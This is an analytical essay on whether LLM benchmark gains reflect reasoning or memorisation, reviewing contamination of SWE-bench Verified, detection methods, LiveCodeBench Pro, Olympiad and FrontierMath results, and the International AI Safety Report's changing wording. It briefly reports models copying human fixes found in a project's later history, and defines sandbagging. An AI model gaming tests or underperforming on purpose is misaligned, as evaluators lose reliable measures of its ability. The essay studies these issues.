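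These examples show what kinds of error models make, but not how often they make them. Later studies measured the gap between models and people on other tests. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a task from the SpatialViz benchmark, on which people score about 79%. The best earlier result was 36.25%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61% on a different set of tasks and people scored 88%. The update was therefore right that leading models were much worse than people, and this was still true of GPT-5.4 in July 2026.

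None of these tests measures memorisation. Measuring it would require comparing familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty. *Show, Don't Tell* also gives a reason not to treat spatial errors as failures of reasoning in general. It concludes that the main difficulty is keeping track of how objects relate to each other and imagining them from another viewpoint, more than following several steps. GPT-5.4 was 41 points behind people on tasks classed as spatial understanding but 21 points behind on those classed as spatial reasoning.

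### Right answers with flawed working

Bengio and colleagues cite the last two studies in the update's paragraph, *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* by Boye and Moell and *Thinking Machines* by Asperti and colleagues, for the finding that models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic. Flawed working is evidence of error but does not show that a model memorised anything.

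Suppose, for example, that a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The pupil has applied a bad rule that happens to work, rather than memorised the answer. A chain of thought is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, so a model that wrote the same thing might have used the bad rule, recalled that 16/64 is 1/4 and then invented a justification, or found the answer properly and explained it badly.

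Changing the numbers might show which of these had happened, though reading the solution more closely would not. If the fraction becomes 12/28, a model that crosses out matching digits will give 1/8, one that repeats a stored answer may still give 1/4, and one with a sound method will give 3/7.

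## Contaminated benchmarks and memorised code

The October 2025 update makes its most definite claim about memorisation when it discusses programming. Models showed "up to 35% verbatim text overlap" with the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The update concludes that the models "had memorised benchmark questions during training", without the "may" and "suggests" it uses when discussing pattern-matching.

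The claim bears on one of the update's main examples of progress, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best models solved almost none of its problems at the beginning of 2024, 40% in late 2024 and more than 60% by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, each a project's full collection of code. The model receives the code from before the fix and the "issue", a written report of the problem. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests to check whether the bug is gone. The issues and the human fixes are on GitHub, a public website from which AI developers collect training data.

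### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. A checker might split each question into runs of eight words and look for the same runs in the training text. Short runs cause false alarms because phrases like "how many are left at the end of" are common, while long runs miss copies with a few words changed. A match can also be harmless. If a reading test quotes a newspaper article, the training data may contain the article but not the test's questions or answers. Nobody outside the developer can run the search if the training data is secret.

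Outsiders can test the model instead. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it continues word for word, or hide one of the answer options and ask for the missing text. If a model completes a long, unusual passage exactly, it almost certainly trained on that passage. Failure proves little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Outsiders could also measure how predictable the test's wording is to the model, but Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, point out that this requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies do not give.

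A third method compares scores on problems from before and after the model's training data cutoff, as the Apple researchers did with two years of the AIME exam. It depends on knowing the cutoff date, and a developer may add newer material in later stages of training. The newer problems may also be harder, or may be rewritten versions of old ones.

Researchers can also write a new test whose questions match the old ones in style and difficulty. This needs no access to the training data, but it is expensive and the match is never exact. The regenerated school problems in GSM-Symbolic are a cheaper substitute. The stronger models scored only slightly lower on them, although the October update cites only the study's largest drop.

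For their general warning about contamination, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of detection methods by Deng and colleagues (2024) and a paper by Singh and colleagues (2024) on when contamination matters. None of the four methods is enough on its own to fully determine when contamination matters, because finding a leak does not show how much it raised the score. Comparing one model's accuracy on leaked and clean questions can mislead, because the most frequently copied questions may also be the easiest. A fairer comparison would include a second model that never saw the leaked questions, to show how much easier they were to begin with.

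### The study behind the 35%

The figure comes from Liang and colleagues at Purdue University and Microsoft. Without access to any training data, they set tasks that should be very difficult for a model that had not seen the code before. They then compared results on SWE-bench Verified with results on similar material, assuming that ordinary coding skill should work about equally well on both.

In one task, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to name the file that contained the bug. They were given only the issue and the repository's name, with no code or list of files. In another task, the researchers gave models the issue and the faulty file, but removed every function (a named block of code that does one job) that the human fix had changed. The models had to write the missing functions, and the researchers measured how much of the result matched the human version.

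| Source of the issues | Number | Correct file named | Highest overlap with the human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench problems, same repositories | 200 | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | Below 53% | 13.9% |

About a quarter of the issues mentioned a file path or import statement that could give the answer away, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers excluded those issues. Naming the right file is a large part of the work, because more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified problems need changes to only one file, according to earlier research cited in *RepoMirage* (2026). *RepoMirage* itself found that GPT-5 looked at a single file in 53.8% of the problems it solved.

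The file-naming results are consistent with two kinds of memory, one of particular bugs and one of the projects as a whole. Models did somewhat better on SWE-bench Verified than on newer issues from the same repositories, so they may have remembered particular bugs. But the top score fell by only eight points on the newer issues, and by at least another 15 points on other repositories. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the twelve projects well. A programmer who has worked on a project for years could also name the right file from a bug report without cheating. But the model shouldn't be expected to do as well on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

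### What the percentages measure

Liang and colleagues calculated the 35% by taking every run of five consecutive tokens in the model's function and counting how many also appeared in the human version. A function of 104 tokens contains 100 such runs, so 35 matches would give 35%. Those matches could come from one unbroken passage of 39 tokens, which would be hard to explain without memorisation, or from dozens of short fragments that any programmer might write. Liang and colleagues call this kind of measure noisy for code, because correct solutions to the same problem inevitably share some text. The comparison between groups therefore matters more than the 35% itself.

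The October update therefore misdescribes the finding. The overlap was with the solutions, not with the benchmark's questions, which the researchers had given to the models in the prompt. The 35% is also the highest result for any model, not a typical one. The update follows the study's abstract in attributing the 18% to "other coding benchmarks". RefactorBench, a different kind of benchmark, did reach 18.1%, but the 18.2% result came from newer issues in SWE-bench's own repositories.

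Remembering solutions would be worse for the benchmark than remembering questions, but overlap with the human code does not necessarily show that a model has done so. A bug fix often changes only a few lines of a function, and the rest may have been public for years, so a model that had read an old version could reproduce much of the human code without having seen the fix. Newer issues may involve newer code, which would lower the overlap even if the model had memorised nothing from the benchmark. To distinguish these cases from memorised fixes, one would have to count only the lines that the fix changed.

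Liang and colleagues ran a similar test in a third task, showing eight models the code that came just before each fix and asking them to continue it without a description of the bug. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on between 11.7% and 31.6% of the problems. Some passages may have been short enough to guess, and the researchers did not report the same test on other benchmarks, so it is unclear how many matches came from ordinary skill.

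The rate rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, as one would expect if memorisation explained part of the rise in scores. OpenAI's models do not follow this pattern. The reasoning model o3-mini was far better than GPT-4o at programming contests, but it had the lowest rate of all, at 11.7%, compared with about 18% for GPT-4o.

The study concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified "may be partially driven by memorization". This is a fair reading of the evidence, but none of the three tasks measures how many problems a model would have failed to solve without memorisation.

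### How much memory adds to the score

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the repositories. They replaced names throughout the code, so "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered functions, rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. Their software translated the model's commands back into the original names, so the same tests could check the result.

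| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the loss on the whole benchmark. Even on those problems, the model kept three-quarters of its score.

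Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Rewording the issue did not affect the two OpenAI models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Changing the names lowered the three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points. This is further evidence against the October update's description. If the models had relied on memorised questions, new wording should have lowered their scores, unless they still recognised the questions. They seem to have relied more on knowing the code.

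Anyone would find the disguised code harder to follow, even without having seen the original, because the new names are misleading. A programmer would expect "QuerySet" to handle a set of database queries, but "LedgerSuite" sounds like accounting software. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 issues that people had written after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and the disguise increased the number of steps it took by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

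This is the best evidence that familiarity had raised the older scores, but it comes from one model and a small number of solved issues. If the disguise had lowered the model's score by the same proportion as before, the model would have solved four or five fewer issues, and chance could hide a difference of that size. The four models were also mostly the cheaper versions that companies offer, so the strongest models could lose more or less.

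In one example from the study, a model went almost straight to the right file and fixed a bug in Django, a popular tool for building websites, in 37 steps. With the names disguised, it took 217 steps, most of them spent exploring, and submitted the same fix. The model could fix the bug without relying on memory, but memory made the work much quicker.

Bengio and colleagues put the danger more strongly in the February 2026 report, writing that contamination can produce scores that reflect a model's "capacity to memorise answers" instead of its true ability. They cite four references, one of them from industry. Results that Chen and colleagues published seven months later suggest that this contrast is too sharp for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the score remained after the disguise, so it reflected both ability and familiarity.

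Bengio and colleagues cite a single reference for the claim that most developers do not track or disclose contamination. Some developers publish a good deal about their training data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on an NVIDIA model, lists the collections of software problems used in training. One is SWE-rebench, from which Chen and colleagues later took their 110 new issues. A collection like this can supply unseen problems only if researchers keep adding new issues, because developers train on the earlier ones.

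### Answers inside the test

Models can also find answers without remembering them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who examined 251 fixes that a GPT-4 system had produced for SWE-bench. For 82 of these fixes (32.67%), the issue contained the complete solution. A model could copy the solution from the issue even if its developer had removed the benchmark entirely from the training data.

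*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) identified transcripts in which models working on SWE-bench Verified looked through a project's later history and found the human fix, which they could then copy without working out a solution. This inflates the score as contamination does, but searches of the training data would never detect it. Disguising the names would not reliably prevent it either, since a model could still read the solution in the issue.

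### LiveCodeBench Pro

Bengio and colleagues follow the SWE-bench figures with results from *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to minimise contamination. Its 584 problems come from programming contests, including the International Olympiad in Informatics. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues recorded each problem during the contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online. Without external tools, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

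The October update reports the last two figures accurately, but introduces them with the word "similarly", which wrongly implies that they are also signs of contamination. There is no contaminated version of the test to compare them with, and the hard problems were simply very hard. Zheng and colleagues put a problem in this tier if its difficulty rating was above 3,000, and write that such problems defeat more than 99.9% of contestants.

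The ratings use the Elo system, familiar from chess. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Under the usual formula, a contestant rated *r* solves a problem rated *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)).

The researchers rated o4-mini-high at 2,116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. The rating formula gives a person at that level about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and less on anything harder. A very good human programmer who is not among the world's best would therefore probably score zero on the hard tier too. The formula is only a rough guide to models, since o4-mini-high did better on the medium tier than the formula predicts for a typical problem there.

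The types of problem that models solved are more relevant to memorisation. Models did well on problems that call for standard techniques, whose code appears many times in training data, and on problems that need long, systematic derivations. They did much worse when the solution depended on noticing something new about the problem, and most models' ratings there fell below 1,500. Reasoning models improved most on combinatorics and on problems that depend on known techniques, and less on those that needed a new observation. This supports a moderate version of the sceptics' view, in which training had mainly taught models to combine known methods, although doing this correctly on an unseen contest problem is already a form of generalisation.

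These results were soon out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2,887 for that model and 2,439 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. By the same formula, a contestant rated 2,887 would solve a problem rated 3,000 about 34% of the time. The benchmark changes as new contests take place, so the 2025 and 2026 ratings may not come from the same problems. But the rise of 771 points since o4-mini-high is far too large for a minor difference in the test to explain.

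Recording problems early does not prevent later models from training on them. When Meta tested its model Muse Spark in 2026, it used LiveCodeBench Pro problems from April to June 2025. Solutions could have been online for months by then, so a high score on those problems is weaker evidence of generalisation than it would have been in the week of the contest.

Leaked solutions cannot explain a high score in a live contest, because the problems are new. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, an AI system called Ultra-CC scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and the threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that the system worked during the contest itself, with the same time limits and internet restrictions as the human contestants. Its developers had adapted it for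 the event, but in later runs without those adaptations it averaged 521.72, still above the best human score.

### What developers did about SWE-bench Verified in 2026

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a more carefully checked version of SWE-bench. It has since published an analysis of why the benchmark no longer reliably measures the coding ability of leading models. Chen and colleagues cite this analysis as a starting point for their own work. Other developers continued to report scores on SWE-bench Verified. Meta repaired the tests for five of the benchmark's problems before evaluating Muse Spark. For three of those problems, even the correct human solution had failed the tests. Such repairs make the scores more accurate but don't remove contamination.

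The benchmark's makers ran a new comparison of current models in February 2026, using the same simple agent for each. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the companies that built the models. The comparison covered the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, 231 of which come from Django. Independent testing prevents a company from choosing a favourable setup, but it does not remove any advantage a model gains from having memorised Django's code.

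Researchers have also built replacements with newer issues, including SWE-bench Live, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Pro. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified but only 54.2% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The gap does not measure contamination, because SWE-bench Pro may simply be harder.

The change from one model to the next is more informative. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro. If the newer model had improved only by remembering more of the old fixes, its score should have risen less on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Verified leaves less room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference, and developers can also train on the public part of SWE-bench Pro.

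## How the February 2026 report restates the issue

Bengio and colleagues published the second full report about four months after the October update and left out the update's paragraph on whether recent gains reflect genuine reasoning. The terms "genuine" and "pattern-matching" do not appear in the report's capabilities chapter, its discussions of reliability and evaluation, its conclusion or its glossary. A reader could easily miss the change because the report's lists of recent developments start from January 2025 and so pass over the update.

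The report keeps some of the old vocabulary but uses it differently. "Memorise" occurs once in these parts of the report, in a passage on contamination. The report describes all models as learning "patterns", without suggesting that this is inferior to reasoning. "Generalise" is more common, but it usually refers to whether an ability or a safeguard carries over to a different setting, such as from mathematics to law. The dispute over benchmark scores is about whether a model can solve new problems of the same kind, such as new problems in mathematics. A model could do that and still fail to carry the ability over to law.

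| Subject | October 2025 update | February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Are the gains genuine reasoning? | A paragraph giving reasons for doubt | No discussion; "rapid advances in mathematical reasoning" |
| What "reasoning" means | A footnote leaves the deeper question open | A glossary entry describes what reasoning systems produce |
| Success without the intended ability | Possible "pattern-matching" | Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests |
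| Contamination | Models "had memorised benchmark questions" | An evidence gap |
| Generalisation | Not mentioned in the debate paragraph | Experts disagree about subjects beyond mathematics and programming |

The introduction to the 2026 capabilities chapter retains one question from the October paragraph, whether the models' flaws will be fixed. The report no longer includes the suggestion that the flaws reveal how models get their right answers. Its section on current capabilities keeps only GSM-Symbolic from the five studies previously cited as grounds for doubt, and uses it as an example of unreliability.

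### A definition instead of a footnote

Bengio and colleagues also dropped the footnote on "reasoning" and "think". In the glossary, they define a reasoning system as one that "generates intermediate steps or explanations through chains of thought" before its final output. This definition describes the same observable change as the footnote, but omits the statement that scientists and philosophers still debate what it amounts to. They sometimes put "reasoning" in quotation marks, but they also write about mathematical reasoning without them.

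The February 2026 report defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". By this definition, a model that has memorised an exam is capable of passing it, as long as the questions don't change. How the model finds the answers doesn't matter, so it is more useful to ask which conditions its performance depends on.

Defining capabilities this way makes sense because there is little evidence to review about a process that nobody can reliably observe. The International AI Safety Report says in its chapter on risk management that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside a model can mislead when people use them incorrectly.

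The report is less careful about chains of thought. Its glossary states that a chain of thought can "indicate how [the model] arrived at its answer", although the October update had warned that this record is unreliable. The report also cites *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) to support the point that chains of thought can be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive, although the paper's title is about whether they are accurate.

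### Jagged capabilities

Bengio and colleagues replace the debate with the observation that capabilities are "jagged". Their examples go well beyond reasoning. Models state falsehoods, lose track of long projects, miscount objects in pictures and cannot yet control robots well enough to do housework. They also know much more about some places than others. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of questions about everyday culture in Ethiopia.

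These failures probably have different causes. Everyday customs are facts a model has to learn, so more Ethiopian text in the training data would probably help with those, but it would not help a model count the objects in a picture. "Jagged" is a safer term than "pattern-matching" because it describes the results without explaining them. In October, the writers listed poor spatial reasoning among the reasons to doubt that models reason. Presenting it as one weakness among many, as they do in February, is a fairer use of the evidence.

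The term is also a warning to policymakers not to assume that a model that does well on a hard task can do easier ones. An employer can assume that a person who passes a medical exam can also read a simple chart. The employer has to check this for a model, whether it passed the exam by reasoning or from memory.

But the advice does not help anyone predict where a model will fail. Suppose a tax office wants a model to check returns. If the model relies on resemblance to familiar cases, the office should worry about unusual returns and rules that changed after training. If the main problem is that errors accumulate over long texts, a routine 200-page return is risky unless someone splits it up, while a short but unusual one may be safe. An office that knows only that capabilities are jagged would have to test every kind of return.

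### The evaluation gap

The "evaluation gap" between tests and real use is the broader of the two ideas, and one study that Bengio and colleagues cite illustrates it. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The scores did not reflect this large difference in behaviour, which would be a problem even if every model had reasoned its way to every answer.

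In October, the question was how a model had arrived at its answers, whereas the evaluation gap concerns what else a model with a given score will do. Researchers can investigate the second question by observing the model at work, without first agreeing on a definition of reasoning. The answer is also closer to what a government needs to know. If a model can give a novice dangerous instructions, the immediate risk is the same whether it recalled them or worked them out.

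The difference also matters when the government has to choose a safeguard. The February 2026 report says that developers can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering its training data. This should work well if the danger comes from recalled facts, but less well if the model can work out the missing facts from general science. The government therefore needs to know something about how the model gets its answers before deciding how far to rely on filtering.

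The term also covers several problems that have little in common: contamination, outdated tests, narrow tasks, uses that testers did not foresee, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test. Sandbagging makes scores too low, whereas contamination makes them too high, so the gap does not always mean that a system is less capable than it looks, although most of the report's examples are of that kind.

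The list also includes shortcuts, and this passage is the closest to October's claim about pattern-matching. The writers explain that models can find correct answers in multiple-choice tests using "shortcuts rather than more robust methods", which inflates their scores. This claim is better than October's because it identifies a feature of the test that someone could change. But it comes about 70 pages after the section on current capabilities, where the writers present high scores on MMLU and GPQA, both multiple-choice tests.

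The causes need separating because narrowing the gap between exam scores and real performance doesn't always improve a system's work. For example, a system might score 80% on a legal exam but handle only 50% of real case files correctly, with leaked exam questions accounting for 10 points of the difference and documents missing from the real files accounting for the other 20. A fresh exam would lower the score to 70% but leave performance on real files unchanged. Teaching the system to ask for missing documents could raise its performance on real files to 70%, which would help the people whose cases it handles.

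### Contamination as an evidence gap

In October, Bengio and colleagues presented contamination of SWE-bench Verified as a finding. In February, they discuss contamination under the heading "Evidence gaps". They drop the misdescribed figure of 35% without giving another estimate. SWE-bench Verified still appears in the section's main chart of progress, and the caption does not mention contamination. Bengio and colleagues explain that contamination can inflate scores but do not say whether it affected the scores in the chart.

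The new framing is useful to policymakers because it draws attention to the lack of disclosure, which they could change. The International AI Safety Report explains elsewhere that companies limit what they reveal about training data, partly to protect intellectual property and security. It recommends no policy, but a government could ask developers to report how much of a benchmark was in their training data without asking them to publish the data. That would be more practical than asking them to prove that a model reasons.

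The word "gap" can wrongly suggest that nothing is known about the effect, when outside researchers already had ways to judge whether it was likely to be large or small. The chapter also omits the January 2025 edition's principle that a model can both memorise and reason, which would have helped readers interpret a contaminated score.

### What most experts agree AI cannot do

Bengio and colleagues come closest to a verdict on reasoning in a table of what "most experts agree" that general-purpose AI can and cannot do. According to the table, it can solve "well-posed, exam-style" problems in graduate-level mathematics and science, but not problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". Compositional reasoning means combining many facts or steps that depend on one another.

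The table has no citations. The writers do not name a survey, explain who counts as an expert or define "most". In their section on the future, they cite an expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute for predictions about progress and adoption, not for agreement about what AI can do now. The table may reflect the judgement of the writers and their reviewers, which would be worth knowing, but readers cannot check this.

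The entry also brings back a limitation involving novelty that the January 2025 edition had dropped from its list. This follows a year in which models made some of their largest gains in mathematics.

The gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad appear directly after the table and are hard to reconcile with it. The table does not define "novel insight", and most people would say that a contestant who solves an Olympiad problem has had an insight. The phrase could mean an idea that is new to mathematics, which would exclude Olympiad problems because they have known solutions that contestants are expected to find within hours. "Heavy compositional reasoning" is even harder to reconcile with the scores, because an Olympiad proof usually consists of many steps that depend on each other.

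The writers might also have meant that only specialised systems could do this. Their section on how developers build AI describes the Olympiad systems as "specialised for mathematical problem-solving". But in October, Bengio and colleagues had called them general-purpose models. One of the two references for the newer description is also about a general-purpose model: Huang and Yang's (2025) *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*.

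Other parts of the same chapter also conflict with the table. The report describes FrontierMath as a set of unpublished problems that require "creative proof strategies" and techniques from several areas of mathematics, and says GPT-5 solved about 25% of them. About a quarter of the problems are at Olympiad level, the easiest tier, so GPT-5 could have earned its whole score there. But the report adds that recent models showed some ability even on the hardest tier, which consists of research-level questions. This supports the claim that models rarely solve such problems, but not that they cannot.

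The chapter's list of general-purpose AI also includes AlphaEvolve, a Google agent. The writers cite it as an example of systems that have discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. They note that such advances often depend less on the newest models than on how developers combine a model with other software. The table is about general-purpose AI, a term the writers use for whole systems as well as the models inside them. The example is therefore relevant even if, as a sceptic could argue, the novelty did not come from the model.

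"Cannot" is a risky word because, as the writers warn later in the section, performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples, which makes it difficult to prove that a system is unable to do something. Results from 2026 have made the entry on novel insight out of date, but the evidence available in December 2025 already warranted weaker wording.

### Beyond mathematics and programming

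The report describes disagreement about reasoning most explicitly in its section on capabilities by 2030, where Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree on whether advances in problem-solving "will generalise beyond mathematics and programming". In October, the writers doubted whether better scores in mathematics reflected real reasoning. They now accept the advances in mathematics and ask how far they will spread, which is a separate question because an expert could be confident that the advances are real but doubt that they will extend to other fields.

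The February 2026 report cites nobody on either side of this disagreement. For its next claim, that most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, it cites OpenAI's system card for o1 and two Google DeepMind announcements about the Olympiad. In all three sources, companies are describing their own systems. The sources help show where developers have concentrated, but not what independent experts think.

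The chapter gives a good reason to expect uneven progress. Programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, but nobody has an equally reliable check for a strategic plan or a scientific hypothesis. When models train on their own unchecked output in such fields, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Researchers are exploring whether separate models could do the checking, but the chapter describes this approach as largely theoretical.

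The disagreement is therefore about what models learn from problems with checkable answers. They may learn habits that are useful anywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and abandoning a bad idea, or they may mostly learn techniques for the kinds of problem that earned rewards. To find out, researchers would have to train a model only on mathematics and code, then compare it with a version without that training on unfamiliar legal cases, for example.

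The report names law and science as fields that need such tests. Yet a chart in its previous section shows a reasoning model improving on graduate-level science questions, as well as on mathematics, when it has more computing time. The science questions come from GPQA, and answering multiple-choice questions is a much narrower task than doing research. Still, the chart is some evidence that the benefits of reasoning techniques extend beyond mathematics and programming.

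The same uncertainty reappears in four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In "Progress slows", reasoning systems "fail to generalise as well as hoped", and investment and computing power also grow more slowly. AI systems become useful assistants that are good at standard kinds of structured reasoning but poor at learning new skills. If rapid progress continues instead, they become expert collaborators that can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. All four scenarios are described as plausible, and none is assigned a probability.

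Together, the table and the forecast imply a moderately sceptical view, in which models are good at exam-style problems in subjects where answers are easy to check, but lack original insight even there and may not do as well elsewhere. The report never states this as its position, and a reader would have to combine passages from two sections to find it.

### Where the report takes a position

In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues say that contributors differ on the speed of future progress, the severity of the risks and the adequacy of safeguards. They do not list whether models reason or memorise. They report "a high degree of convergence" on some findings, including that capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected. The report therefore treats the gains as real improvements in what AI can do, but maintains that test scores often overstate AI's practical value.

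The report takes no position on how models produce those gains, how widely the gains will spread, or how much contamination has inflated particular scores. Its writers warn policymakers against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical use, and advise them to plan for several outcomes. That is reasonable, but a government with a limited budget also has to decide which outcome to prepare for first, and evidence about why scores have risen would help it choose.

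In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs, said more definitely that AI "has shifted from passive pattern recognition towards active reasoning and autonomous action". It also warned that if a model has memorised a test's answers, its performance "may not generalize to similar questions".

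## Results on problems the models had not seen

A model cannot recall an answer that did not exist when its developer trained it. Results on new problems are therefore the best evidence that memorisation alone does not explain benchmark gains. The clearest example in the International AI Safety Report is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems.

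### Two Olympiads in 2025

The organisers of the Olympiad choose six new problems each year and keep them secret until the contest. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours and must write full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns few marks. OpenAI's experimental model worked with the same format and constraints, according to Scientific American. It solved five problems completely, at seven marks each, and its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal.

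The answers could not have leaked, but olympiad problems call for familiar techniques found throughout training books for contestants. Google DeepMind also gave its model a collection of worked solutions and some advice on such problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said it had not built its model for the contest. Human contestants prepare from the same kinds of books, and applying old techniques correctly to an unfamiliar problem is still generalisation.

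Four months earlier, leading models had done badly on a similar exam. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave them the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest and had experts mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model less than 5%. The models skipped steps that needed proof, assumed that patterns in small cases would continue, and presented failed proofs as complete. Yet reasoning models were already scoring well on AIME, which requires only numerical answers. Training that rewards correct final answers could explain this contrast, because it does little to teach a model what a proof requires.

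Leaked questions cannot explain the improvement by July, since both sets of problems were new. July's gold-medal results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were good evidence of what AI could do, but not of what a typical customer would get, because they came from models that the public could not yet use. Grok 4, which people could use, earned only 11.9% on the same Olympiad.

### Humanity's Last Exam

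Humanity's Last Exam contains only new questions that leading models of the time got wrong. This screening removed most of the questions those models could answer, which partly explains why early models scored below 5%. A model of equal ability that was not used in the screening would probably have scored somewhat higher, so part of the early rise in scores may not reflect progress.

Most of the questions have been public since early 2025, and developers may have trained later models on them. The organisers kept a private set to help detect this. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Tools make the score harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web might look up a fact or find the question itself.

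Some of the official answers are also in dispute. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions it examined conflicted with published research. Wrong official answers lower the score of a model that gets those questions right, but they can also help reveal contamination. If 29% of the answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer can score at most 71% on those questions. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the official answers or shared the question writers' misconceptions. The 74.2% score covers every subject, so it cannot be used to tell which of these happened.

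The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. The large rise therefore does not depend on faulty questions. But refining old questions cannot undo a leak, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than a score on a new Olympiad.

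### FrontierMath and First Proof

FrontierMath offers better protection because Epoch AI keeps most of the problems unpublished. Mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark, and each has an answer that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians learned of this only after OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI had held back some solutions for independent tests.

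Outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI kept to the agreement. Even a developer that keeps to it can use the problems to learn which topics its models should practise. But access alone poorly explains the later gains, because OpenAI already had access when GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the problems in 2025. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), models had reached 94% by September 2026. Leaks could explain that rise only if newer models had learned much more from the same material than GPT-5 did.

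FrontierMath checks only final answers, whereas First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, required complete proofs of ten research-level results. Its authors had solved the problems but not published the solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before they were solved.

This design made recall very unlikely, but it could not control how people used the models. OpenAI's first attempts involved human prompting that broke the challenge's rules, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. An expert who tells a model which approach looks promising has done part of the reasoning. OpenAI later said that a simple prompting strategy could now handle problems of this kind, which would remove the need for most of that help.

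### Open problems in 2026

An unsolved problem has no solution that could have leaked into a model's training data. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

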